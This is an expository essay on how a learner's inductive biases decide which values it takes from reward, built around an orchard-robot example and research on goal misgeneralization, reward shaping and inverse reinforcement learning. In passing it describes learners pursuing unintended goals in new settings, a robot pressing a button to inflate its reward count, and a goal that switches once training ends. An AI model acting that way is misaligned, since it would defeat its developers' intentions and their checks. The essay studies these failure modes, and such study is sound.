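# How inductive biases determine which values a learner acquires from reward

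## Why reward alone does not settle what a learner comes to want

Reinforcement learning trains a learner with a numerical signal, the reward, which strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. Engineers use it on game-playing programs, robots and language models (the systems behind chatbots). The reward alone does not settle what the learner comes to want, because there are many ways to describe what earned it. These descriptions all fit what happened in training but can differ about almost anything else.

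Suppose a farmer puts a robot to work in an orchard. A camera over the basket recognises apples, and the robot gets one point of reward for each one that drops in. Every apple the robot meets in training is red, round and ripe, and the farmer wants all of them. The only other things lying around are leaves, twigs and jagged grey stones, which earn nothing. After a few weeks, the robot fills baskets with apples quickly and leaves everything else alone.

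The robot may be acting on any of at least five goals. It may want to get red things, round things, or ripe fruit into the basket, to give the farmer what she wants, or to make the camera's count high. Each goal is a utility function, which describes what a learner acts to bring about by ranking outcomes and specifying how strongly each is preferred. In the orchard, all five lead to the same picking and the same points. Four new situations show how they differ, assuming that the farmer has no use for a ball but would be glad of a pear, and that the camera still counts only apples.

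| The robot acts for | A red ball | A ripe green pear | The farmer now wants the apples left on the tree | A button that raises the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things in the basket | Takes it | Leaves it | Keeps picking | Ignores it |
| Round things in the basket | Takes it | Leaves it | Keeps picking | Ignores it |
| Ripe fruit in the basket | Leaves it | Takes it | Keeps picking | Ignores it |
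| What the farmer wants | Leaves it | Takes it | Stops | Ignores it |
| A high reward count | Leaves it | Leaves it | Keeps picking | Presses it |

The rows for red and round are the same because none of the four tests separates the two, as a green ball would. More varied training would also have helped. For example, a smooth round stone in the grass would have counted against the row for round, because a robot seeking round things would have wasted time on it. Researchers disagree about how readily training produces a learner that acts for the reward itself, as in the last row.

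### What reward does in training

The robot acts according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the robot senses. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the robot's behaviour is more or less random at first.

Gradient descent is the usual procedure for setting them. Given some measure of error, calculus shows, for every weight at once, which way a tiny change would reduce the error fastest. The training program makes that change and repeats the process, often a very large number of times. With reward the aim is to raise a number, so the same step runs uphill. If θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the reward that the policy earns on average, each step is

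θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes and α is a small step size. The program cannot work out the slopes exactly, since it does not know how the orchard works, and so it estimates them from trials. It lets the robot act, then makes an action more probable if more reward than usual followed it, and less probable if less did. These are called policy gradient methods. Developers usually train language models on reward in the same way, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains, with the model's answers as the actions. The reward in that case is often a proxy, for example the score from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, because it is hard to write down exactly what the developers want.

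The orchard example does not depend on a faulty proxy, which is a separate problem, because every point went to an apple that the farmer wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a learner can competently pursue an unintended goal in a new setting even when all its feedback in training was correct.

Reward enters a learner's update as a number that sets the size and direction of the change. If the learner is rewarded for picking a ripe red apple, that number doesn't identify whether the apple's colour or its ripeness mattered. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that if reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then any selection for reward is equally a selection for reaching red objects. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as shaping a network's computations than as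 a kind of utility function. The essay covers only policy gradient methods that use no learned model of the environment, but its argument about selection applies to any procedure that picks policies by their score.

The robot uses the same weights in every situation, so changing them to make picking more likely at this tree also changes what it would do in front of a red ball. Training therefore determines the robot's response to a red ball, even though the robot has never encountered one.

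Researchers call the ball out of distribution. The distribution is the range of situations that training draws on and how often each occurs. A wet apple on an unfamiliar branch is new, but it is similar to what the robot has seen before, and the robot will very probably pick it. The ball, the pear, the change of mind and the button differ from anything in training. There is no sharp border between the two kinds of novelty. Shah and colleagues show that a learner's own actions can also produce new situations. For example, a robot that works fast enough will pick every apple and then face an orchard without apples for the first time.

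### Reward, predicted reward and what the learner acts for

People often confuse three things. The first is the reward function, the rule that turns events into points. In the orchard, it consists of the camera and the counter, which are outside the robot. The robot doesn't need to sense its points, because the training program can use them to adjust the weights without giving them to the policy as input.

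Many learners also have an internal estimate of future reward, called a value function, which has nothing to do with moral values. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The robot's estimate would be high beside a laden tree and low in a bare corner, although the robot earns no points for being in either place. In training, the program can use the estimate as the "usual" against which it compares each action. The estimate is a prediction learned from limited experience, so it may be badly wrong about the ball.

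A learner's utility function describes what it acts to bring about, which is separate from the reward it receives and from its estimate of that reward. In some designs, the utility function and the estimate are nearly the same. A robot that imagines several outcomes and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward is in effect using the estimate as its utility function. Even so, the estimate might be high for a red ball when the camera that assigns reward would give the ball none. Textbooks say that the goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise reward, which correctly describes the training procedure but leaves open what the trained policy pursues.

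### What it means to ascribe a utility function

We can say that the robot acts to get ripe fruit without finding a list of preferences inside it. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour if the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Such goals are usually expressed as utility functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) justifies this by citing theorems in decision theory, which show that preferences satisfying certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility. Real learners may satisfy these axioms only roughly, in which case a utility function is only a rough description of them.

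*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure Dennett's idea. The measure compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system pursues a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, and the other assumes that it acts at random. The score is how much higher the natural log probability of the system's actual choices is, on average, under the first prediction than under the second. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

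The same calculation applies to the robot. If it repeatedly chooses between an apple and a stone and takes the apple 80% of the time, "red things in the basket" and "ripe fruit in the basket" both score 0.19. The other three get the same score, because all five rank the apple above the stone. The measure cannot distinguish them, however many times the robot makes this choice.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) turn this difficulty into a general objection. A mouse looking for cheese might want a particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not settle for cheese it could eat only tomorrow. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from more specific versions of it. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that measures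 of it show only how well a formal model fits.

We can accept much of this objection without giving up the notion. If we say that the robot acts for ripe fruit, we are predicting how it will respond to pears and balls, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong. But the objection does show that every claim about a learner's motives goes beyond the evidence for it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) argues that records of a language model's ordinary behaviour are too weak to separate rival motives, so researchers should also examine the model's internal workings and stage interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results. Putting a ball in the robot's orchard is an intervention of this kind.

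A utility function can also predict a learner's choices well but predict almost nothing about its effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since simply urging them to do well produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did not ignore the promised outcome, since attaching a harmful cause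 made their work worse.

Even for choices alone, the evidence is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test, which varies statements by degrees to see whether a model's preferences shift accordingly, and finds current models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. It argues that one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers without learning whether the values behind them extend to new cases. For a learner like the robot, that is the main question. A utility function is therefore best read as a description that may hold across many situations, a few, or hardly any.

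### Inductive bias and the value generalisation prior

Let R(U) be the average reward of a learner that competently pursues a utility function U in the training situations, and let R* be the highest average reward that any policy could reach there. U is reward-compatible if R(U) is close to R*. Competent pursuit can require knowledge, since a robot can serve the farmer's wishes only if it has some way of knowing them. All five rows of the table meet this definition, but "stones in the basket" clearly does not.

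When more than one function does well in training, something other than reward must determine which one the learner acquires. Shah and colleagues explain that, in learning generally, two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but differ on new data. Which one training reaches, they say, depends on the network's inductive biases and on random effects, such as its initial weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines inductive biases as the assumptions a learning algorithm makes to generalise beyond its training data.

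Wilson (2025) uses curve-fitting as an example in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Suppose some points lie on a straight line, and the formula being fitted has many adjustable terms: x, x², x³ and so on. Countless wiggly curves pass through every point exactly, but a fitting method that penalises the higher powers more heavily will return the straight line. Wilson calls such a preference among equally good fits a soft inductive bias, because it excludes nothing outright. A learner needs some bias, since a robot without any would have no more reason to pick tomorrow's apple than to bury it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines the hope of a universal learning method, concludes that every computable learning procedure has to make restrictive assumptions.

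The value generalisation prior is this bias as it applies to values, meaning how strongly a learner leans towards each utility function before reward has distinguished between them. The term has precedents. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people carry values over from familiar options to new ones using an inductive bias, by which they mean prior beliefs about the rewards of untried options. For AI systems, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe "implicit priors" that help determine which motivations a system acquires when training favours several equally. "Prior" is a term from probability theory, but the learner need not store a list of utility functions with a probability for each. In principle, one could estimate the robot's leanings without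 looking inside it, by training thousands of copies in the same orchard from different random weights and counting how many go for the ball.

*What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of hypotheses about future systems, includes the argument that reward does not constrain behaviour out of distribution at all, and that the prior determines it. That is slightly too strong, because reward has at least made a taste for stones unlikely, which affects what the robot will do anywhere. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the highest possible reward, so a strong prior can also preserve motivations that are not quite reward-compatible. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their essay, concedes that the model leaves out reflection, by which an AI system might revise its own motives after training, and allows that this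 could turn out to be the dominant cause.

This raises two questions. The first is what determines which of the utility functions compatible with its rewards a learner adopts. The second is whether learners of different designs would come to want the same things if they received the same rewards for the same apples. A robot with a black-and-white camera cannot come to want things because they are red, while one built on a language model starts out with some notion of ripeness and of what a farmer might want.

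## Which utility functions fit the same rewards

Infinitely many utility functions are reward-compatible after any training, but some of them lead to the same choices everywhere, so it doesn't matter which of those the robot acquires. Writing utility functions and reward functions in the same form, as a number for each step an agent takes, helps separate these harmless differences from the ones that matter. Let R(s, a, s′) be the number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent's total is the sum of these numbers along its route, with each step's number multiplied by the discount factor γ one more time than the previous step's. γ is usually a little below 1, so later steps count for less.

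### Differences that never affect behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of routes. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a less obvious change that also preserves the best policy. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent therefore gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

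Suppose the orchard has three places: a gate, a path and a tree. The robot starts at the gate, and its day ends when it reaches the tree. It earns 10 on arrival if it walks to the path and then to the tree, or 6 if it pushes straight through the nettles. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the gate, 5 for the path and 0 for the tree.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
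| Gate to path | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Path to tree | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Gate to tree, through the nettles | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |
| Path back to gate | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 | −3.2 |

Under the original rewards, the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the nettles are worth 6. Under the new ones, the path is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the nettles are worth 4. Both totals have dropped by 2, the potential of the gate, so the path is still better by 3. The potential of the path cancels out, because the new rewards add it when the robot steps onto the path and subtract it when the robot leaves. Only the potential of the starting place remains, and the robot can't change where it started. Klassen (2016), in slides presenting the paper, notes that this holds for every policy, so policies that were nearly the best remain so.

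Other bonuses can change the best policy. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at its goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction but subtracts nothing for steps back. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle scores more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when the simulated cyclist they were rewarding for driving towards a goal rode in circles around its starting point. A potential prevents this because the trip back loses the points gained on the trip out. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

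Once trained, a robot with the new numbers takes the path only where a robot with the old numbers would, even though the 2.5 it gets for stepping onto the path might suggest that it likes the path for its own sake. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect on every update as starting the learner with different estimates of what each action will earn. Robots learning from the old and new numbers can therefore behave differently if training stops early.

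### Differences that training leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact condition for two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, to have the same best actions. It must be possible to assign each state a worth Ψ(s) such that, for every action a,

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are best under R₁. In other words, no action yields more than the state is worth, and only the best actions yield all of it. If the data show only what a best policy does, the equality condition applies only in the states that this policy visits. The reward-compatible set is slightly larger, since its members need only come close to the maximum reward.

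Suppose there is also a shed one step from the gate, and entering it ends the day without reward. The robot could have gone there in training but always took the path, which was worth 9. A utility function that gives 8 for entering the shed is reward-compatible, and so is one that gives −1,000. One that gives 12 is not, because a robot pursuing it would have gone to the shed and earned nothing. Training therefore sets an upper limit on the utility of entering the shed, but no lower limit. The utility of entering a place that was out of reach throughout training, such as the neighbour's orchard, has no upper limit either.

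If a utility function labels each of k objects that the robot could not have met in training as worth collecting or not, there are 2^k possible labellings, and all of them fit the same training rewards. Ten objects allow 1,024 labellings, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90. One reward for a new object would halve the number, but rewards for another million apples would not change it. If the labels are strengths of preference instead of yes or no, there are infinitely many. How likely each labelling is depends on the learner's prior. Utility functions that have nothing to do with fruit also fit the rewards if an agent pursuing them would have earned reward as a means to something else.

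Training also can't determine how much a robot values each of two features that always appeared together. Let the robot's utility for an object be a × (red) + b × (round), where each bracket is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Every apple is red and round, and every stone is neither. An apple is then worth a + b and a stone is worth 0, so training can determine the sum of a and b but not their individual values. With a sum of 1, the robot might care only about red (a = 1, b = 0), care only about round (a = 0, b = 1), or love red and dislike round (a = 2, b = −1). That last robot would value a red brick at 2, an apple at 1 and a green ball at −1. Adding a single green ball to training would determine both weights, provided that utility is a sum of this kind. If n features always appear together, n − 1 of their weights are free.

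The video game CoinRun has the same structure. The player earns a reward for reaching a coin, and in the training levels the coin is always at the far right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a simple program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. In one level, the agent kept jumping at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The researchers' method compared images from the new levels with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A human only needed to answer one yes-or-no question to choose between them. An agent then trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

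A goal can be reward-compatible even if the training data contradict it, as long as pursuing it rarely loses much reward during training. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn no points. The reward record is enough to infer that shields are only a means. But the training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so an agent that preferred shields to apples did well. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept choosing shields over apples after the monsters were gone.

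### How much more data would help

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, faces the same ambiguity from the observer's side. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found it to be large. The set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is also a bias, one that the designers put in by hand. *Offline Inverse RL* describes a more recent approach that computes the whole set of compatible functions and leaves the choice among them for later.

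Skalse and colleagues ask what an observer could not determine even with unlimited data of a given type. They assume the observer is right about the process that generated the data.

| What the observer sees | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every action that is best, in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A noisy policy, in which better actions are more probable | Potentials, and shifts of reward between possible results of one action |
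| The total reward of each complete run | Potentials that are zero at the start, and steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potentials that are equal at all starting states, and steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

Noisy judgments reveal more about a utility function than perfect ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a judge who sees two runs with total rewards G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)), where β measures the judge's accuracy. If β is 1, the judge prefers the better run 73% of the time when its total is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time when it is 3 points higher. The error rate therefore shows how large the difference is. A perfect judge would reveal only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to decide whether, say, a guaranteed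 pear is better than a 50% chance of an apple.

In an unchanging environment, most of these data are enough to find the best policy, but they may not be if the environment changes. Suppose the robot shakes a branch, and the apple lands in the basket half the time and on the grass otherwise. Rewards of 2 for the basket and 0 for the grass average 1 per shake. So do rewards of 0 and 2, or of 101 and −99, and an observer who sees only the robot's policy can't distinguish them. If a new basket catches 90% of the apples, the averages become 1.8, 0.2 and 81. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever values we choose for the actions whose odds have changed, some reward function produces those values and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself. The researchers also say that if the new environment contains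 very different states, the reward function a learning algorithm arrives at will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

The obvious way to narrow the set of fitting utility functions is to vary the data. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources narrows the set further when each rules out functions that the other does not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose choices are noisy in a known way. They find that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. The robot could be trained in orchards that contain balls, pears and green apples, though this would not separate utility functions that differ only over things the designers left out.

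### Agents that may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, habits and errors. The observer knows the agent's complete policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

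Every reward function R passes this test, because one can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since π already specifies its behavior in them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever an assistant does for the agent, the assistant's shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

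A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object in question. Imagine that the farmer picks her fruit on time but always prunes too late. A sensible observer would say that she wants a healthy orchard and puts off dull jobs. But there are also three degenerate ways to produce exactly the same behaviour:

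- She wants nothing, and her planner carries out π whatever the reward function.
- She gets 1 point for doing what π prescribes at each moment and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the most immediate points.
- She loses 1 point for doing what π prescribes, and her planner takes the action with the fewest points.

The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Running any compatible planner on its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π once we add a brief instruction to run it. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair is π with a line or two added, so its complexity is close to the minimum.

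Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then behaves exactly like the sensible pair (p, R), and its description is longer only by two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't rule out that the farmer wants a ruined orchard and is very bad at getting one, even if she actually wants a healthy one and is fairly good at getting it.

To show that simplicity favours a wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is. A sensible pair has to specify how far every decision falls short of the agent's own goals, and human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and thousands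 of years of work on the subject have produced no simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes.

This is the weaker half of the argument. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the farmer's behaviour, if her brain works by wanting things and planning for them. The same reasoning would also seem to cast doubt on physics, where one can split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in silly ways, such as laws that merely list everything that happens. Most people still trust simplicity to find the right laws. But physicists mainly want to predict what happens, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already do that perfectly. The observer still has to decide which of the farmer's actions were mistakes, and it is unclear that any short program could work this out from her behaviour. These objections also don't rule out the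 twin (−p, −R), which is about as simple as the sensible pair however simple the other pairs are.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs do about as well if one also counts running time. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex does not exclude degenerate solutions either, since one can use the first degenerate pair in some situations and the second in the rest. Looking inside the agent is more promising. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may be fond of him and hope that he wins. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence tells her that he will probably win, she wants him to have it. Even this requires knowing what the parts of her decision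 procedure stand for.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can read each other's motives because they share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. The discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring human values from behaviour, includes an example of a "mistake model" in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. That assumption is reasonable, but it could be false.

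### From observers to learners

An observer of the farmer is trying to recover values the farmer already has, whereas training creates the robot's values, so they can be wrong only by differing from what the farmer intended. This changes which utility functions fit. The zero function is consistent with any behaviour an observer sees, but it isn't reward-compatible, because a robot indifferent to everything has no reason to pick apples. The requirement of competent pursuit also excludes the farmer's perverse twin.

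But reward doesn't enforce this competence separately. Training adjusts the policy as a whole, so a wrong goal can earn full reward if a matching error cancels it. A robot that wanted stones but mistook every apple for a stone would fill its baskets with apples, as intended. If an engineer later corrected its vision, it would start collecting stones. Such a robot is unlikely, but it shows that improving a system's abilities can expose a goal that its training never tested.

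Simplicity also plays a different role for an observer than for a learner. An observer chooses a prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that one popular choice is inadequate. A learner's bias comes from its design and history, and researchers have to discover it by experiment, so the theorem doesn't predict that neural networks will acquire degenerate values. It does apply to anyone who tries to infer a trained network's values from its behaviour alone. The results about missing data apply directly to learners.

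### Why every learner needs a bias

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows how general this problem is. It defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds not examined before t. Similarly, the robot may want apples until training ends and stones afterwards, and no reward during training can count against this goal.

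Goodman pointed out that whether grue is an artificial compound with a date in it depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise. Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Goodman's solution was that we rightly prefer words like "green" because we have a long record of using them in successful predictions. This preference depends on our history, which another learner might not share.

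David Wolpert proved a related point in the 1990s with his no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose the robot has to guess which of three new objects the farmer wants. Each object is either wanted or not, so there are eight possible answers. Whatever the robot guesses about an object, it is right in four of the eight, so on average it gets 1.5 of the three objects right. This average is the same for a robot that guesses by ripeness, one that guesses at random and one that does the opposite of what it learned in training. Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible target function has equal weight and the tests include only cases outside the training data. He and William Macready proved a similar result for methods of searching for the best option.

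These theorems depend on the equal weighting, which also makes them little help in choosing a learner in practice. Under that weighting, a thousand sweet red apples give no reason to expect the next one to be sweet. The actual world is much more regular, and a learner whose bias suits its regularities will predict better than one whose bias doesn't. The theorems do show that no learner can do better than its rivals without assuming something about the world.

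Regularities in the world help a robot less in learning values than in learning facts. Redness and sweetness go together because ripening causes both, and a robot with a bias towards causal explanations might work this out and correctly predict that a ripe green pear is sweet. If it predicted wrongly, tasting the pear could reveal the mistake. But the pear's taste can't show whether the robot should want ripe things or red ones, and once the rewards have stopped, a robot that fills its basket with red balls will find nothing it would count as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. What the farmer wants is also a fact that a robot could learn, but doing what the farmer wants is only one of the goals that fit the rewards.

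## How a prior decides between utility functions that fit equally well

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, shows exactly how much a learner's prior leanings matter. For two rival hypotheses, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose two minds work in the orchard, and each considers only two hypotheses, that ripe things earn points or that red things do. Mind A starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "ripe", and Mind B starts with odds of 1 to 9.

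A red, ripe apple is equally likely to earn a point under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more such apples leave the odds unchanged. Then a ripe green apple earns a point. The counter sometimes makes mistakes, so let the probability of this be 0.8 if ripeness earns points and 0.04 if redness does. The likelihood ratio is then 20 in favor of ripeness.

| | Mind A: odds for "ripe" | Mind B: odds for "ripe" |
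|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| After 1,000 more red apples | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| After one green apple that earns a point | 80 to 1 (98.8%) | 20 to 9 (69%) |
| After two | 1,600 to 1 (99.9%) | 400 to 9 (97.8%) |

One green apple reverses Mind B's opinion, but A's odds are still 36 times B's, as they were at the start, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. This difference matters less as both minds approach certainty. Even a mind that started at a million to one against "ripe" would favor it after five green apples, though a mind that gave "ripe" zero probability never would.

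These odds are about what earns points, and a mind still has to turn them into choices. It can use both hypotheses to do so. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers an agent that has to act in a new environment when many reward functions fit what it has seen. It shows that the policy with the smallest average shortfall across those functions is the best policy for their weighted average. If the right kind of thing is worth 1, Mind A at first values a ripe green pear at 0.8 and a red ball at 0.2, while Mind B values them at 0.1 and 0.9. After one green apple, both prefer the pear, but B would trade it for three balls, while A would want more than 80.

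A learner may instead settle on a single utility function, as a trained network might. We can then read the percentages as frequencies. Out of many copies of Mind A that had encountered only red apples, 80% would come to want ripe things and 20% would come to want red things.

### How people value things they have never tried

Gershman and Niv apply Bayes' rule to human guesses about untried options. In their model, each option in some setting, such as each dish at a restaurant, has its own chance of being rewarding. These chances cluster around a shared average, b, which acts as the inductive bias. The coupling, ρ, measures how tightly they cluster. If a diner knows b and has tried a dish C times, with R good results, the best estimate of the dish's chance is

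(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

The estimate is the same as if the diner had tried the dish another ρ times and enjoyed it on a fraction b of them. If a dish was good 8 times out of 10 and b is 0.6, the estimate is (8 + 3) / 15 = 0.73 when ρ is 5 and (8 + 12) / 30 = 0.67 when ρ is 20. The second estimate is lower because tighter coupling pulls it further towards the average. For a dish the diner has never tried, R and C are zero and the estimate is b, or 0.6.

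Usually the diner doesn't know b and has to infer it from all the dishes so far, so one good meal raises expectations of the rest of the menu. Gershman and Niv show that, for a given b, a simple learner reaches the same estimates without explicit Bayesian calculation. It starts every option at b and, after each trial, moves its estimate toward the result by a fraction 1 / (C + ρ + 1) of the gap between them, where C counts the earlier trials. With b = 0.6 and ρ = 5, a first good meal moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4/6 = 0.67, as the formula does. A starting value and a learning rate can therefore have the same effect as a prior, even if the learner represents no hypotheses.

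Researchers tested the model on 14 Princeton undergraduates, who played farmers on six planets. On each of 60 trials per planet, a student saw a picture of a crop, moved a slider to show how likely it seemed to yield a reward, and then saw whether it did. New crops kept replacing old ones. The students' ratings of crops they had never seen rose steadily with the average reward on that planet so far. They also picked the better of two crops from the same planet 68% of the time, so they were not just rating the planet as a whole. When fitted to all but one of the planets, the model predicted ratings on the one left out better than learners that start every crop at zero or at some other fixed value.

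In a second experiment, 15 students made choices instead of predictions. On each of 12 planets, they chose 100 times between a reference crop, which gave a reward half the time on every planet, and another crop, which was replaced every 9 to 19 trials. The changing crops gave a reward 75% of the time on fertile planets and 25% on infertile ones. Students chose a new crop on its first appearance more often when the earlier crops had done better, and the model again predicted their behaviour better than both alternative models. Students also chose bad crops less often later in their time on a planet, which fits the idea that they had become more certain of their estimate of b.

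The samples were small, and the researchers had told students in the first experiment that some planets were more fertile than others, so those students didn't have to discover that the crops had something in common. Students also chose new crops more than 40% of the time on planets where earlier ones had produced a reward only 20% of the time. The model accounts for this by assuming that people start out optimistic about planets in general, but people may also simply like new things. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compares four accounts of why people explore and finds that novelty-seeking fits most participants' behavior best, ahead of information-seeking.

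"Value" in these experiments means expected reward. The students wanted money throughout and were guessing which crops would earn it. The results are good evidence that people generalize their expectations to untried things in a way that roughly follows Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence about how people come to want new things for their own sake.

### How experience can shape a prior

A prior can itself come from earlier learning, so minds A and B might have started out identical. Suppose each has worked in other orchards, where the points sometimes went to ripe things and sometimes to red things, and uses the formula above to estimate how often ripeness counts, treating each orchard as one trial. Both minds begin with b = 0.5 and ρ = 2, which is like having seen one orchard of each kind. Mind A then works in three orchards where ripeness counted and arrives at (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, or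 odds of 4 to 1 for ripeness. Mind B works in eight where colour counted and arrives at (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. In the present orchard they disagree about a green pear entirely because of their different histories, and seeing a thousand red apples would not resolve the disagreement.

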